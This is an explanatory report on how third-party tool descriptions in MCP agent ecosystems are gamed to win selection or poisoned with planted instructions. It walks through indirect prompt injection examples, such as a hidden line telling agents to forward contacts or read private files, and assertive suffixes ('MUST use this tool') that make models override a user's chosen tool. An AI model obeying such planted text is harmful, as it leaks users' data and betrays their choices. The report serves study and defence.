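# Tool poisoning and metadata gaming in AI agents that use many third-party tools

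## How does an AI agent find, choose and call a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that do things like send an email or read a file. After each call, the agent reads the result and either calls another tool or answers. Many tools come from third parties, and the agent chooses among them by reading short texts that their providers write. Providers can abuse this in two ways. Metadata gaming means wording the text so that agents select a tool more often than its merits warrant. Tool poisoning means planting instructions or false guidance in the text so that the agent acts against its user. Both work through the normal way agents find and use tools, so neither needs a software bug.

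Agents usually reach third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, which any agent that supports the standard can discover and call. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise in downloads within the year. Downloads include automated builds, so they only loosely indicate how many people use MCP.

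### One request, from question to answer

A user asks an assistant, "Will it rain in Lyon tomorrow?" The language model has no forecast for tomorrow, so it needs a tool.

The user finds a weather server in a registry, which is a catalogue of third-party tools, and adds it to the assistant's settings. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the application the user talks to, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is the program that provides the tools. The weather server could be local or remote. A local server is a software package that runs on the user's machine, under the user's identity and with access to the user's files. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the host reaches it over the web.

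The client then sends the server a message named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant page of the current specification, has a weather tool as its example. Adapted to the Lyon question, the definition looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city on a given date",
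  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "City name" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

A tool's metadata consists mostly of its name, its description and its parameter schema, which lists the tool's inputs and describes each one. A provider can also add annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the description is free text, with no limit on length or constraint on content. A server may later change its list of tools, and can notify the client when it does.

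The host copies the tool definitions and the user's question into the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces any output. The model decides whether it needs a tool and which one fits. It selects `get_forecast` and writes a short structured request containing the tool's name, "Lyon" and tomorrow's date.

That request is only text, so nothing runs until the host parses it and the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the same contents. The server's code looks up the forecast and returns something like "Lyon: light rain, 9°C". The host appends this result to the context, and the model uses it to answer the user.

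The specification says hosts "should" show users which tools the model has, ask for confirmation before a call, and always leave a human able to refuse. It does not say "must", and the same page describes tools as "model-controlled", so how much the user sees depends on the host.

This example has only one tool, but real agents usually have more. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started a random sample of servers and found that the median server offered 8 tools and the largest 300. Tools from different providers also overlap heavily. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, sorted 1.33 million tools by what they do and found 18 that send an email through Gmail, with names like `send_gmail_message` and `gmail_send_email`. They estimated that 98.5% of tools have at least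 one functional alternative and 74.1% have at least twenty. They checked a sample of the tools paired as alternatives and judged 85% of the pairings sound. So the model often chooses between nearly equivalent tools with little except their wording to distinguish them. If an agent has a very large set of tools, the host may first search the set for a few candidates, a step called tool retrieval. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a version that loads rarely used tools only when the model needs them.

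### Why the model reads the description and not the code

A tool includes both the code that does the work and a description for the model. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *TRUSTDESC* that only the description reaches the model. This is hard to avoid with a remote server, because the code sits on the provider's machine and `tools/list` returns only metadata. The host could in principle read a local server's code, but the standard workflow doesn't include that step.

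The gap matters even when everybody is honest. Ye and colleagues give the example of a tool for searching academic papers. Its code contains a branch that filters results by year, but the function the agent calls never passes a year along, so the branch never runs. If the provider's description listed filtering by year, the model could not detect the error before calling the tool. It might not detect it afterwards either, when the tool returned unfiltered papers.

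The model also receives the tool's description together with other instructions. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives the model before a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's API builds one "special system prompt" from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt, if there is one. In Anthropic's template, the tool definitions come before the developer's instructions. OpenAI's early design was similar. A thread on its developer forum, *How to calculate the tokens when using function call*, quotes the company's documentation as saying that functions are "injected into the system message".

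A model therefore receives the developer's instructions and a third party's product documentation in one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give them different weight, but this is a learned tendency that the format does not guarantee.

Documentation and instructions look alike because good documentation for a model consists partly of instructions. Anthropic advises developers to write very detailed tool descriptions, at least three or four sentences each, that cover when the model should use the tool and when it should not. For example, "Use this for forecasts, not for historical data" is honest and useful, but it is also a command. A filter that removed every imperative sentence would damage many legitimate tools.

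The provider also writes the tool's annotations, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of tools had no annotations.

### Skills and app directories

Agents get third-party abilities from several kinds of package, including MCP servers and skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which a file named SKILL.md holds a name, a description and a procedure. The agent loads the procedure into its context when it uses the skill. The procedure may direct the agent to open reference documents, run the bundled scripts or call other tools, all with the agent's own privileges.

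A server supplies functions for the host to call, while a skill supplies directions for using abilities the agent already has. A weather skill might contain only a paragraph on how to query a public forecast service from the command line. This makes skills unusual to inspect. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) contrasts them with ordinary software libraries, which export code, whereas a skill may contain little or no code and still cause real actions on the user's machine.

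Large companies have adopted the format. *@skills* (2026) counts 138 skills in an official Amazon Web Services collection and 92 in Google's. One reason it gives for the appeal is that a provider can reach every agent that can run commands with one command-line program and one skill, instead of maintaining a separate MCP server for each agent.

App directories differ from both mainly in who controls entry. In December 2025 OpenAI opened its ChatGPT app directory to outside developers (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Developers submit the connection details of an MCP server, so the underlying mechanism is much the same as in the Lyon example. But OpenAI reviews each app before publishing it, and users call an app by naming it or picking it from a menu. OpenAI also said it was experimenting with suggesting apps during a conversation, based partly on context and usage, which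 would mean software again makes some of the choices.

### Registries and how big they are

Registries come in three broad kinds. In an open listing, providers publish their own entries. The main one for MCP servers is the official MCP Registry, which launched in September 2025 with an invitation for others to build compatible registries (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It stores metadata about servers and uses DNS, the internet's domain name system, to verify a publisher's claim to a namespace. That check helps establish who published an entry, but not whether the description is accurate. Model Context Protocol expects other catalogues to copy new entries regularly, perhaps once an hour, so an entry accepted there can spread without anybody else looking at it.

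Community indexes gather servers or skills from many places, including code repositories and other registries. Companies run several of the biggest, so "community" refers more to where the entries come from than to who owns the site. The third kind, the vendor's directory, is far smaller. The maker of an agent, such as OpenAI, uses it to decide which tools to offer its own users.

| Catalogue | Kind | Size | Date | Count from |
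|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Open listing, servers | 24,135 | 22 August 2026 | Afsar |
| mcpmarket.cn | Community index, servers | 137,327 | published October 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| Glama | Community index, servers | 61,213 | published October 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| PulseMCP | Community index, servers | 22,021 | published October 2026 | Tang and colleagues |
| Claude connectors directory | Vendor's directory, servers | over 950 | 28 July 2026 | Anthropic |
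| ClawHub | Open listing, skills | at least 85,130 | published November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Community index, skills | over 4 million files | published November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |

The official registry held 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and added about 195 a day over the following 39 days. By Xiong and Zhang's count, ClawHub, the skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 68,096 in mid-July, although the rate of new additions peaked in March.

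These numbers overstate how many tools an agent can use. Tang and colleagues found that 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces represented only 124,267 separate projects, so the average project appears about three times. One marketplace, AgentForge, had 15,049 records, of which 57 led to a usable code repository. Afsar tested whether listed software runs by drawing 400 local servers at random from the official registry and trying to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Of these, 48.8% worked, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed to start.

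The best count of remote servers comes from Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*. On 12 November 2026, they contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 answered without asking for credentials and listed their tools, about 1.18 million in total. Padilla cites just over 21,000 public servers for May 2026, but that figure came from a single scanning service, so the difference may not be due to growth alone.

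### Two abuses of one channel

The general form of the problem is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a line telling AI agents to forward the user's contacts to an outside address. The user would regard that line as data, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request, and a susceptible model will obey it. The attack is indirect because the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where the model will find it. Kai Greshake and colleagues formalised the idea in 2023, before MCP existed. Shaikh and Montaruli identify three places where MCP lets such text in: the tool description, the descriptions inside the parameter schema, and the result that a tool returns. The first two enter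 the context before the agent starts the user's task.

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection through tool metadata. An attacker might publish a weather tool to make the agent do something the user never wanted, such as read a private file and pass its contents along as one of the tool's inputs. Metadata gaming has a more commercial aim, which is to get the agent to call the provider's tool. A provider might describe an ordinary forecast tool as the most accurate available and the right choice for any question about weather, and so collect the traffic or the fees, though the user may still get a good forecast.

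Ye and colleagues found what they consider a real-world case of the second kind, involving two servers that supply programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. The description of Exa's tool advertised "highest quality" context and strongly encouraged models to use the tool for any code-related task. A model could pick Exa's tool even when the user had explicitly asked for Context7.

Researchers use "implicit" tool poisoning to mean different things. Ye and colleagues use it for gaming, and call planted instructions "explicit" tool poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli use it for poisoning that works without the agent ever calling the poisoned tool.

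Researchers usually measure metadata gaming by the selection rate, the share of relevant requests for which the agent picks a given tool. If an agent has no preference among five equivalent weather tools, each should have a selection rate of 20%. A provider who raises its tool's rate to 60% by rewriting one sentence of the description has gained 40 percentage points without changing the tool's code.

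Poisoning is measured by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Shaikh and Montaruli report an overall rate of 22.9% across 12 agent frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. In 64.9% of those successes, the evidence was that the agent had issued the call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, the researchers confirmed contact with the attacker's address, and in the remaining 12.1% they verified that a secret had arrived there. Counting only the stolen secrets would give a rate of under 3% for the same experiment.

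## Why do tool marketplaces reward providers for gaming their descriptions?

A provider earns more when agents call its tool more often, and the number of calls depends heavily on a short description that the provider writes. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a description drastically increase a tool's use. A provider can rewrite its description in minutes, without the engineering work needed to improve the tool.

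### What a provider gains from a call

Providers gain most directly from the fees they charge when agents use their tools. Software stores such as Apify already list tools that charge per use, and Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, found ten competing ones for Amazon data alone. *MPMA* (2025) describes a provider who publishes a paid MCP server and steers agents away from its competitors, and identifies advertising as a second source of income.

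Providers also get data from calls. The model writes the inputs to each call, so the provider of a programming tool learns what its users are building, and the provider of a weather tool learns where they plan to go. This can make calls valuable to a provider even when the tool is free.

Calls can also bring better placement. OpenAI has said it may feature apps that "resonate with users" more prominently in its directory, or have ChatGPT recommend them. If OpenAI judges which apps resonate partly by usage, as in its experiments with suggested apps, the calls a provider gets now help it get more later.

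Suppose five weather tools work equally well, agents make one million forecast requests a month, and each provider charges one cent a call. With equal shares of 20%, each provider gets 200,000 calls and earns $2,000. If one provider exaggerates its description and raises its share to 60%, it earns $6,000 and the other four earn $1,000 each. If the other four do the same, every share returns to 20% and every provider earns $2,000 again, but agents have to choose among five exaggerated descriptions.

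A provider might prefer to stay out of this contest, but a simple model shows what that would cost. Assume the agent picks tools in proportion to the appeal of their descriptions, and that a gamed description has six times the appeal of a plain one. That ratio produces the 60% share above, since 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. The fifth provider's monthly income then depends on how many of its four rivals are gaming:

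| Rivals gaming | Income with a plain description | Income with a gamed description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $667 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $500 | $2,400 |
| 4 | $400 | $2,000 |

In every row, a provider earns more by gaming its description, so it doesn't need to know what its rivals are doing. A marketplace that took a fixed percentage would earn the same in every row, so it would have little short-term reason to intervene.

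The providers in this example end up where they started, and mainly the users lose. Real providers could end up worse off. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested competing web pages and chatbot plugins and found a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by attacking but all of them lose when everybody attacks. With several attackers, the models recommended each of them less often, and sometimes recommended nobody.

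Otherwise legitimate providers can game their tool descriptions too. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assumes such a provider, who can see how often agents call its tool. The provider tries a new name and description, checks the usage statistics, and keeps whichever version agents call most. The paper compares this to A/B testing, the routine commercial practice of trying out different versions of a page on customers.

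### The precedent of search engines

Website owners have long had a similar incentive. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means adapting a website so that it ranks higher in search results. As Nestaas and colleagues explain, search engines recommend some SEO practices, such as descriptive web addresses and text labels for images, and prohibit others, known as "black-hat" SEO. One prohibited practice is keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with search terms so that it matches more queries. Another is link farming. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of quality, so some owners build or buy sites solely to link to their own. Search engines responded with spam policies and penalties, and they rank pages by many signals besides the page's own text.

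Tool providers can pack their descriptions with hundreds of common search terms to influence the software that matches requests to tools. They can also add labels such as "recommended", "most secure" and "fastest" to influence the model that makes the final choice. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists both tactics.

Language models changed what works on the web too. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term generative engine optimisation for rewriting a page to make it more prominent in a language model's answers. They took the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them, and had GPT-3.5 answer from all five. Their main measure was the share of the answer's words in sentences citing that page, with earlier sentences counting for more. An unmodified page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2 and adding statistics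 to 25.2, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested optimising all five pages at once. When every page added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. They saw this as good news for small publishers, who struggle to collect links. The same effect would help a new tool from an unknown provider equally whether the tool is good or bad.

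GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the methods have changed too. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rewriting rules to methods that infer what users want or optimise a page for several related queries together. In the best recent test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, one plain and five rewritten by different methods. Each brand's products had identical specifications and almost identical prices. They then asked ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok to read and rank the six pages.

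One method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text based on the rankings it receives. Its page came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The test favored CORE because its texts had been tuned partly on ChatGPT's rankings and because the researchers supplied the page addresses, so the pages didn't have to be found first. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same texts directly, usually ranked CORE's version last and most often put the plain version first.

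The study also shows that optimisation can lead to false claims. An automated checker flagged 86 of 400 rewritten descriptions for numbers that contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them. These included all 80 descriptions produced by the method that adds statistics. At most six of CORE's 80 descriptions were flagged, so CORE won mostly without invented numbers. However, the checker ignored claims without numbers, so CORE's descriptions may have been inaccurate in other ways.

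### Where the comparison breaks down

Tool providers have the same incentive to game their descriptions as websites have to game search engines, and they can use the same trial-and-error method, but several of the checks on abuse in search don't apply to tools. The site ranked second in a search still gets visitors, whereas an agent that needs a forecast usually calls one tool, so the second choice may get nothing. This makes a small advantage in wording more valuable.

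An agent's user also sees much less than a search engine's user, who can go back from a poor web page and click the next result. The agent's user gets a finished answer, often without learning which other tools were available or why the model didn't choose them. Nestaas and colleagues call manipulation of plugin descriptions "inherently stealthy" for this reason.

Text also influences a language model more than it influences a conventional ranking formula. A tool provider can put an instruction in a description and a model may follow it, whereas writing "rank this page first" on a website won't move it to the top of a conventional search engine. A provider can also attack a rival by calling its product unsafe, which may lead the model to avoid it. Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to push a competitor down in traditional search, apart from removing links to its site.

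Finally, a model picking a tool usually has only the competing providers' own metadata to judge by, whereas a search engine can check a page's claims against links from the rest of the web.

Registries do have some outside evidence in the form of popularity signals, which people use to decide what to install and registries can use to rank search results. Providers can inflate all the common ones:

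- **Downloads** go up each time a program fetches a package, so a script can raise the count. This has already happened on the skill registry ClawHub.
- **Stars** on code-hosting sites cost one click, and a provider can create or buy accounts to supply them.
- **Ratings** can come from friends, paid reviewers or fake accounts that never used the tool.

A provider can also ignore the counter and claim in the description that its tool is popular. One text that Sneh and colleagues tested claimed over 100,000 users worldwide, which the model had no way to check. Even an accurate count of calls is a flawed signal, because it includes calls that providers won through gaming.

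### What economic theory predicts

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then makes a decision that affects them both. In the model, the sender reveals only a range that contains the true value, and messages can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

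Suppose, as in a standard textbook case, that a tool's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent wants to estimate it correctly, and the provider wants the estimate to be slightly too high. If the provider wants it 0.05 too high, its messages can credibly distinguish at most three grades: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. If the provider wants it 0.25 or more too high, no message is credible. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the parties have the same interests, and messages are worthless when one side's gain is the other's loss.

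Each tool provider wants agents to call its tool, however good the tool is. Tang, Bai and colleagues argue that providers will therefore all make whatever claims win calls, until those claims carry no information. Descriptions may stay more informative if providers also care how good the chosen tool is. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) models two competing senders who each value the quality of whichever one the receiver picks, plus a bonus for being picked. In the model, both still reveal roughly how good they are. A provider that depends on its reputation and on repeat customers is in a similar position.

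The theory also assumes that the receiver understands the sender's motives. Such a receiver would ignore the word "best" once every provider used it, and providers would stop profiting from it. A language model may keep responding to the word, in which case providers would keep profiting from gaming their descriptions even after the claims no longer carry any information.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens to good products when buyers can't recognise them. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will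 pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of the people it cheats and the honest business it drives out.

Applied to tools, Akerlof's argument predicts that a provider who invests in accuracy will get no more calls than one who embellishes its tool's description, and will eventually stop investing. The analogy is imperfect because keeping a tool listed costs almost nothing, so good tools may stay in the registry unused instead of disappearing. Also, unlike Akerlof's buyers, users who don't know which tool their agent called can't refuse to buy. Tang, Bai and colleagues saw something close to a market for lemons with only one of the five seller models they tested.

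### Where documentation ends and gaming begins

Rewriting a description can win a provider more calls and also help users, because many descriptions are bad. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. In one of their examples, the description of a stock-price tool mentioned a start and an end date without naming the parameters or giving the format. The model often requested several years of prices when the user had asked about a few weeks. Naming the parameters and specifying the date format fixed this.

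When Hasan and colleagues had a language model add missing information to tool descriptions, agents completed more tasks, with a median gain of 5.85 percentage points. The agents also took 67% more steps and did worse in about a sixth of cases. But the fuller descriptions helped users overall, so a provider who made the same changes would deserve some extra calls.

A high selection rate doesn't prove gaming. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a server whose description met their quality standard, which includes accuracy, against equivalent servers. The model picked it 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A description should be judged by whether it helps the model choose correctly. Good documentation sometimes loses the provider a call, because it includes what the tool can't do.

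Provider texts range from useful documentation to fraud, as these examples for a weather tool show:

| Kind of text | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | "Forecasts up to 7 days ahead; no historical data" | Run the tool |
| Promotion | "The best choice for any weather question" | Compare it with every rival, on some agreed measure |
| False claim | "Forecasts up to 30 days ahead", when the tool stops at 7 | Run the tool |
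| Fraud | Charging for "live forecasts" that the provider knowingly makes up | Compare the results with real forecasts and establish intent |

False claims aren't always deliberate. Wang and colleagues found wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449 of 10,831 servers, and attribute such defects to developers who write the code first and the description last.

Promotional text is the hardest kind to judge. Nestaas and colleagues point out that traditional SEO encourages owners to match their text to what people search for. Language models also tend to favour text that closely matches the request, so a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may win a recommendation whether or not the claim is true. Banning such text would require someone to decide which claims are true. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Preventing Incentive Leakage in ChatGPT App Integrations*,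 one developer proposes a stricter rule that tool descriptions cover only behaviour and contain no promotional language.

Exa's competition with Context7, which Ye and colleagues reported, shows how hard such a rule would be to apply. Besides the claim of quality, the description of Exa's tool (reproduced on Glama's registry page *get_code_context_exa*) includes an instruction that the model "MUST use this tool" if the query mentions exa-code or anything related to code.

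Parts of this are defensible. Exa says it built a dedicated index of code examples, and it publishes an evaluation against competing tools, so its claim about quality has some support. The company also tells users to write "use exa-code" in a prompt to trigger the tool, and a description has to explain a trigger phrase to the model. The server was also free, so Exa wasn't collecting a fee for each diverted call. But the rule goes far beyond the trigger phrase. It covers every programming question, even when the user has asked for Context7, and no evaluation of quality could justify overriding the user's choice.

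The Glama registry's own scoring did little to discourage this. Its *Exa MCP Server* page says that a complete profile improves a server's visibility in search results, and lists quality scores for the server's tools. One Glama review gave the Exa description 4 out of 5 for conciseness, suggested only that the "RULE" phrasing could be better integrated, and said that the emphasis on "highest quality and freshest context" added value.

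## How far can wording alone change which tool a model picks?

To measure how much a sentence like Exa's affects tool choice, researchers give a model two or more tools that do the same job, change the text of only one, and count how often the model calls each. The effects are large. GPT-4.1 chose evenly between the tools until researchers added one sentence to one of them, and then it picked that tool about seven times out of eight.

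### One added sentence

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the simplest design in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an earlier version of their paper on unreliable tool preferences. They took test cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can answer a request by calling a function with the right arguments. Each case had one request and one suitable tool. They added a second tool with the same parameters, edited its description, and ran every case with the two tools in both orders, for 516 tests per edit.

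A tool counted as correctly used if the model called it with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. A model could call both tools, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

The order of the tools strongly affected which one the models used, even before any editing. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. If the edited tool had always come first, the experiment would mostly have measured the effect of its position.

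With order balanced, these were the ratios of the edited tool's correct usage to the original's:

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is the most effective function and "should be called whenever possible" | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Says only that it is the most effective | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Says only that it "should be called whenever possible" | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Says it is "actively maintained" | 4.28 | 1.76 |
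| Longer text | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Several of these combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

The ratios exaggerate the difference between the strongest edits. A ratio of 7.48 to 1 gives the edited tool 88% of the correct usage, and 12.19 to 1 gives it 92%, so the extra claims in the combined edit added little for GPT-4.1.

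On GPT-4.1, claiming that a tool was actively maintained worked far better than naming famous companies or people. The most effective sentence with a name credited OpenAI with developing the tool and reached a ratio of 1.44, while a recommendation from Jeff Bezos reached only 1.09. The number of users claimed made little difference, with a ratio of 1.25 for ten thousand users and 1.27 for ten million. Names and numbers had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

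The edits barely affected whether GPT-4.1 completed the task, as one would expect when both tools do the same thing. It succeeded in 78.9% of cases with the strongest single sentence and in 81.0% when the descriptions were identical.

Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits on ten models. On average, the models correctly used the tool with the assertive sentence in 81.8% of cases and the one with the original description in 7.3%. The most susceptible model was o4-mini, which OpenAI built to reason before answering. It correctly used the assertive tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none, so reasoning did not protect it. Adding more claims weakened the effect on o4-mini, where the combined edit beat the same original description by only 45.4% to 37.8%.

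### Position in the list

Some of the advantage that Faghih and colleagues found for the tool listed first may have come from its name. The two tools' names ended in "1" and "2", and Sneh and colleagues found that this numbering alone can produce drastically different selection rates, perhaps because a model treats it as a ranking.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, controlled for tool names by balancing them as well as the order, and the advantage of coming first remained. With identical descriptions, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each picked a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first. Which position a model favors varies, however. In a separate exploratory test with two neutral descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini picked the first tool in 97% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second in 79%.

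Position seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker. Wang found that position had no effect on GPT-5.4-nano's choice when one tool didn't cover the country or language in the request. Similarly, in the *Toolflation* experiment by Tang and colleagues, two newer and larger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, relied heavily on position only after competing descriptions had become alike.

Tool providers don't normally control the order of the tools, because the host assembles the list. But wording that praises a tool can make up for a lower position. GPT-5.4-nano picked a heavily praised tool in second place 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain tool in first place. For GPT-5.4-mini, the two rates were about equal.

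### Preferences among real tools

Tests with artificial pairs show that wording can change which tool a model picks, but they don't measure how strongly models already favour some real tools over others. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured this with tools from RapidAPI, a commercial marketplace. They built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

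Their measure of bias is the total variation distance from an even split. For five tools with selection rates *P*₁ to *P*₅, it is:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

Suppose one of five tools gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each. An even share is 20%, so the first tool is 40 points above it and the others are each 10 points below. These gaps add up to 80 points, and δ is half of that, or 0.4. This means 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, δ is at most 0.8, when one tool gets every call.

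Averaged over the ten groups, bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.370 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bias towards particular positions ranged from 0.168 for Qwen3 235B to 0.504 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek had the weakest tool bias and the strongest position bias, which again suggests that models choose by order when they have no other basis for choosing.

Five of the seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude and Gemini, tended to favour the same tools. A description that leads one model to pick a tool may therefore lead several others to pick it too.

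Blankenstein and colleagues also scrambled parts of the metadata to see which ones affected the choice of tool. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the descriptions and parameter descriptions with random text shifted the distribution of calls by an average of 0.450, on the same scale as δ. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted it by 0.338. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. Some preferences remained even when they scrambled the names, descriptions and parameter descriptions together, so wording doesn't fully explain which tools models pick.

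Among the 50 real tools, promotional wording was a poor predictor of selection, which seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning, but a linear model using all seven measured features explained less than 40% of the variation in selection.

The two findings are compatible. Blankenstein and colleagues compared existing descriptions, which differ in many ways at once, and 50 tools are too few to separate the effects of those differences well. Faghih and colleagues changed one sentence and kept the rest constant, so their experiment is better evidence of what a provider can gain by adding a boast. The comparison of existing tools is better evidence that relevance mostly drives choices before anyone tries to game them.

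### Searching for the winning text

A provider doesn't have to guess which sentence will work. ToolTweak, the attack by Sneh and colleagues, automates the trial and error. The aim is to find the name and description that make the agent most likely to call the provider's tool, over a whole set of user requests:

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t} \sum_{q \in Q} P\big(\text{agent calls } t \mid s,\; T \cup \{t\},\; q\big)$$

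Here *t* is the provider's tool. The provider can change the tool's name and description, but its parameter schema stays fixed. *Q* is the set of requests, *s* is the agent's system prompt, and *T* is the set of competing tools. The provider can't calculate these probabilities, so it estimates them by counting calls.

In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the competitors' metadata and the scores of earlier attempts, then proposes a new name and description, which the provider tests on the requests. Sneh and colleagues told the model to use subjective wording and implicit comparisons with competitors, but to stay realistic. They tested the method on ten tasks, each with five real tools and 100 requests, and shuffled the order of the tools. They also tested a fixed suffix that combined the assertive sentence from Faghih and colleagues with their claims that OpenAI trusts the tool, that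 it is actively maintained and that it has 100,000 users.

| Average selection rate | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

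ToolTweak's headline result is an increase in a tool's selection rate from about 20% to 81.6% on DeepSeek. The fixed suffix did better on the other five models, by almost 39 points on Grok 3 Mini. ToolTweak's figures are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of several rounds and so includes some luck.

The suffix probably succeeds partly because it tells the model to call the tool whenever possible, while ToolTweak's writing model had to keep its text plausible. Plausible text still has some value to a provider, because ToolTweak's texts kept more of their advantage than the suffix did on most models when the agent paraphrased every description before choosing.

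Most of the gain came in the first two rounds of the search, and the attack still reached a selection rate of about 60% when the provider could see neither the requests nor the competing tools. The selection rate depended more on the model choosing the tool than on the model that wrote the description. DeepSeek picked the promoted tool about 60% of the time whichever model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama typically did so 20% to 40% of the time.

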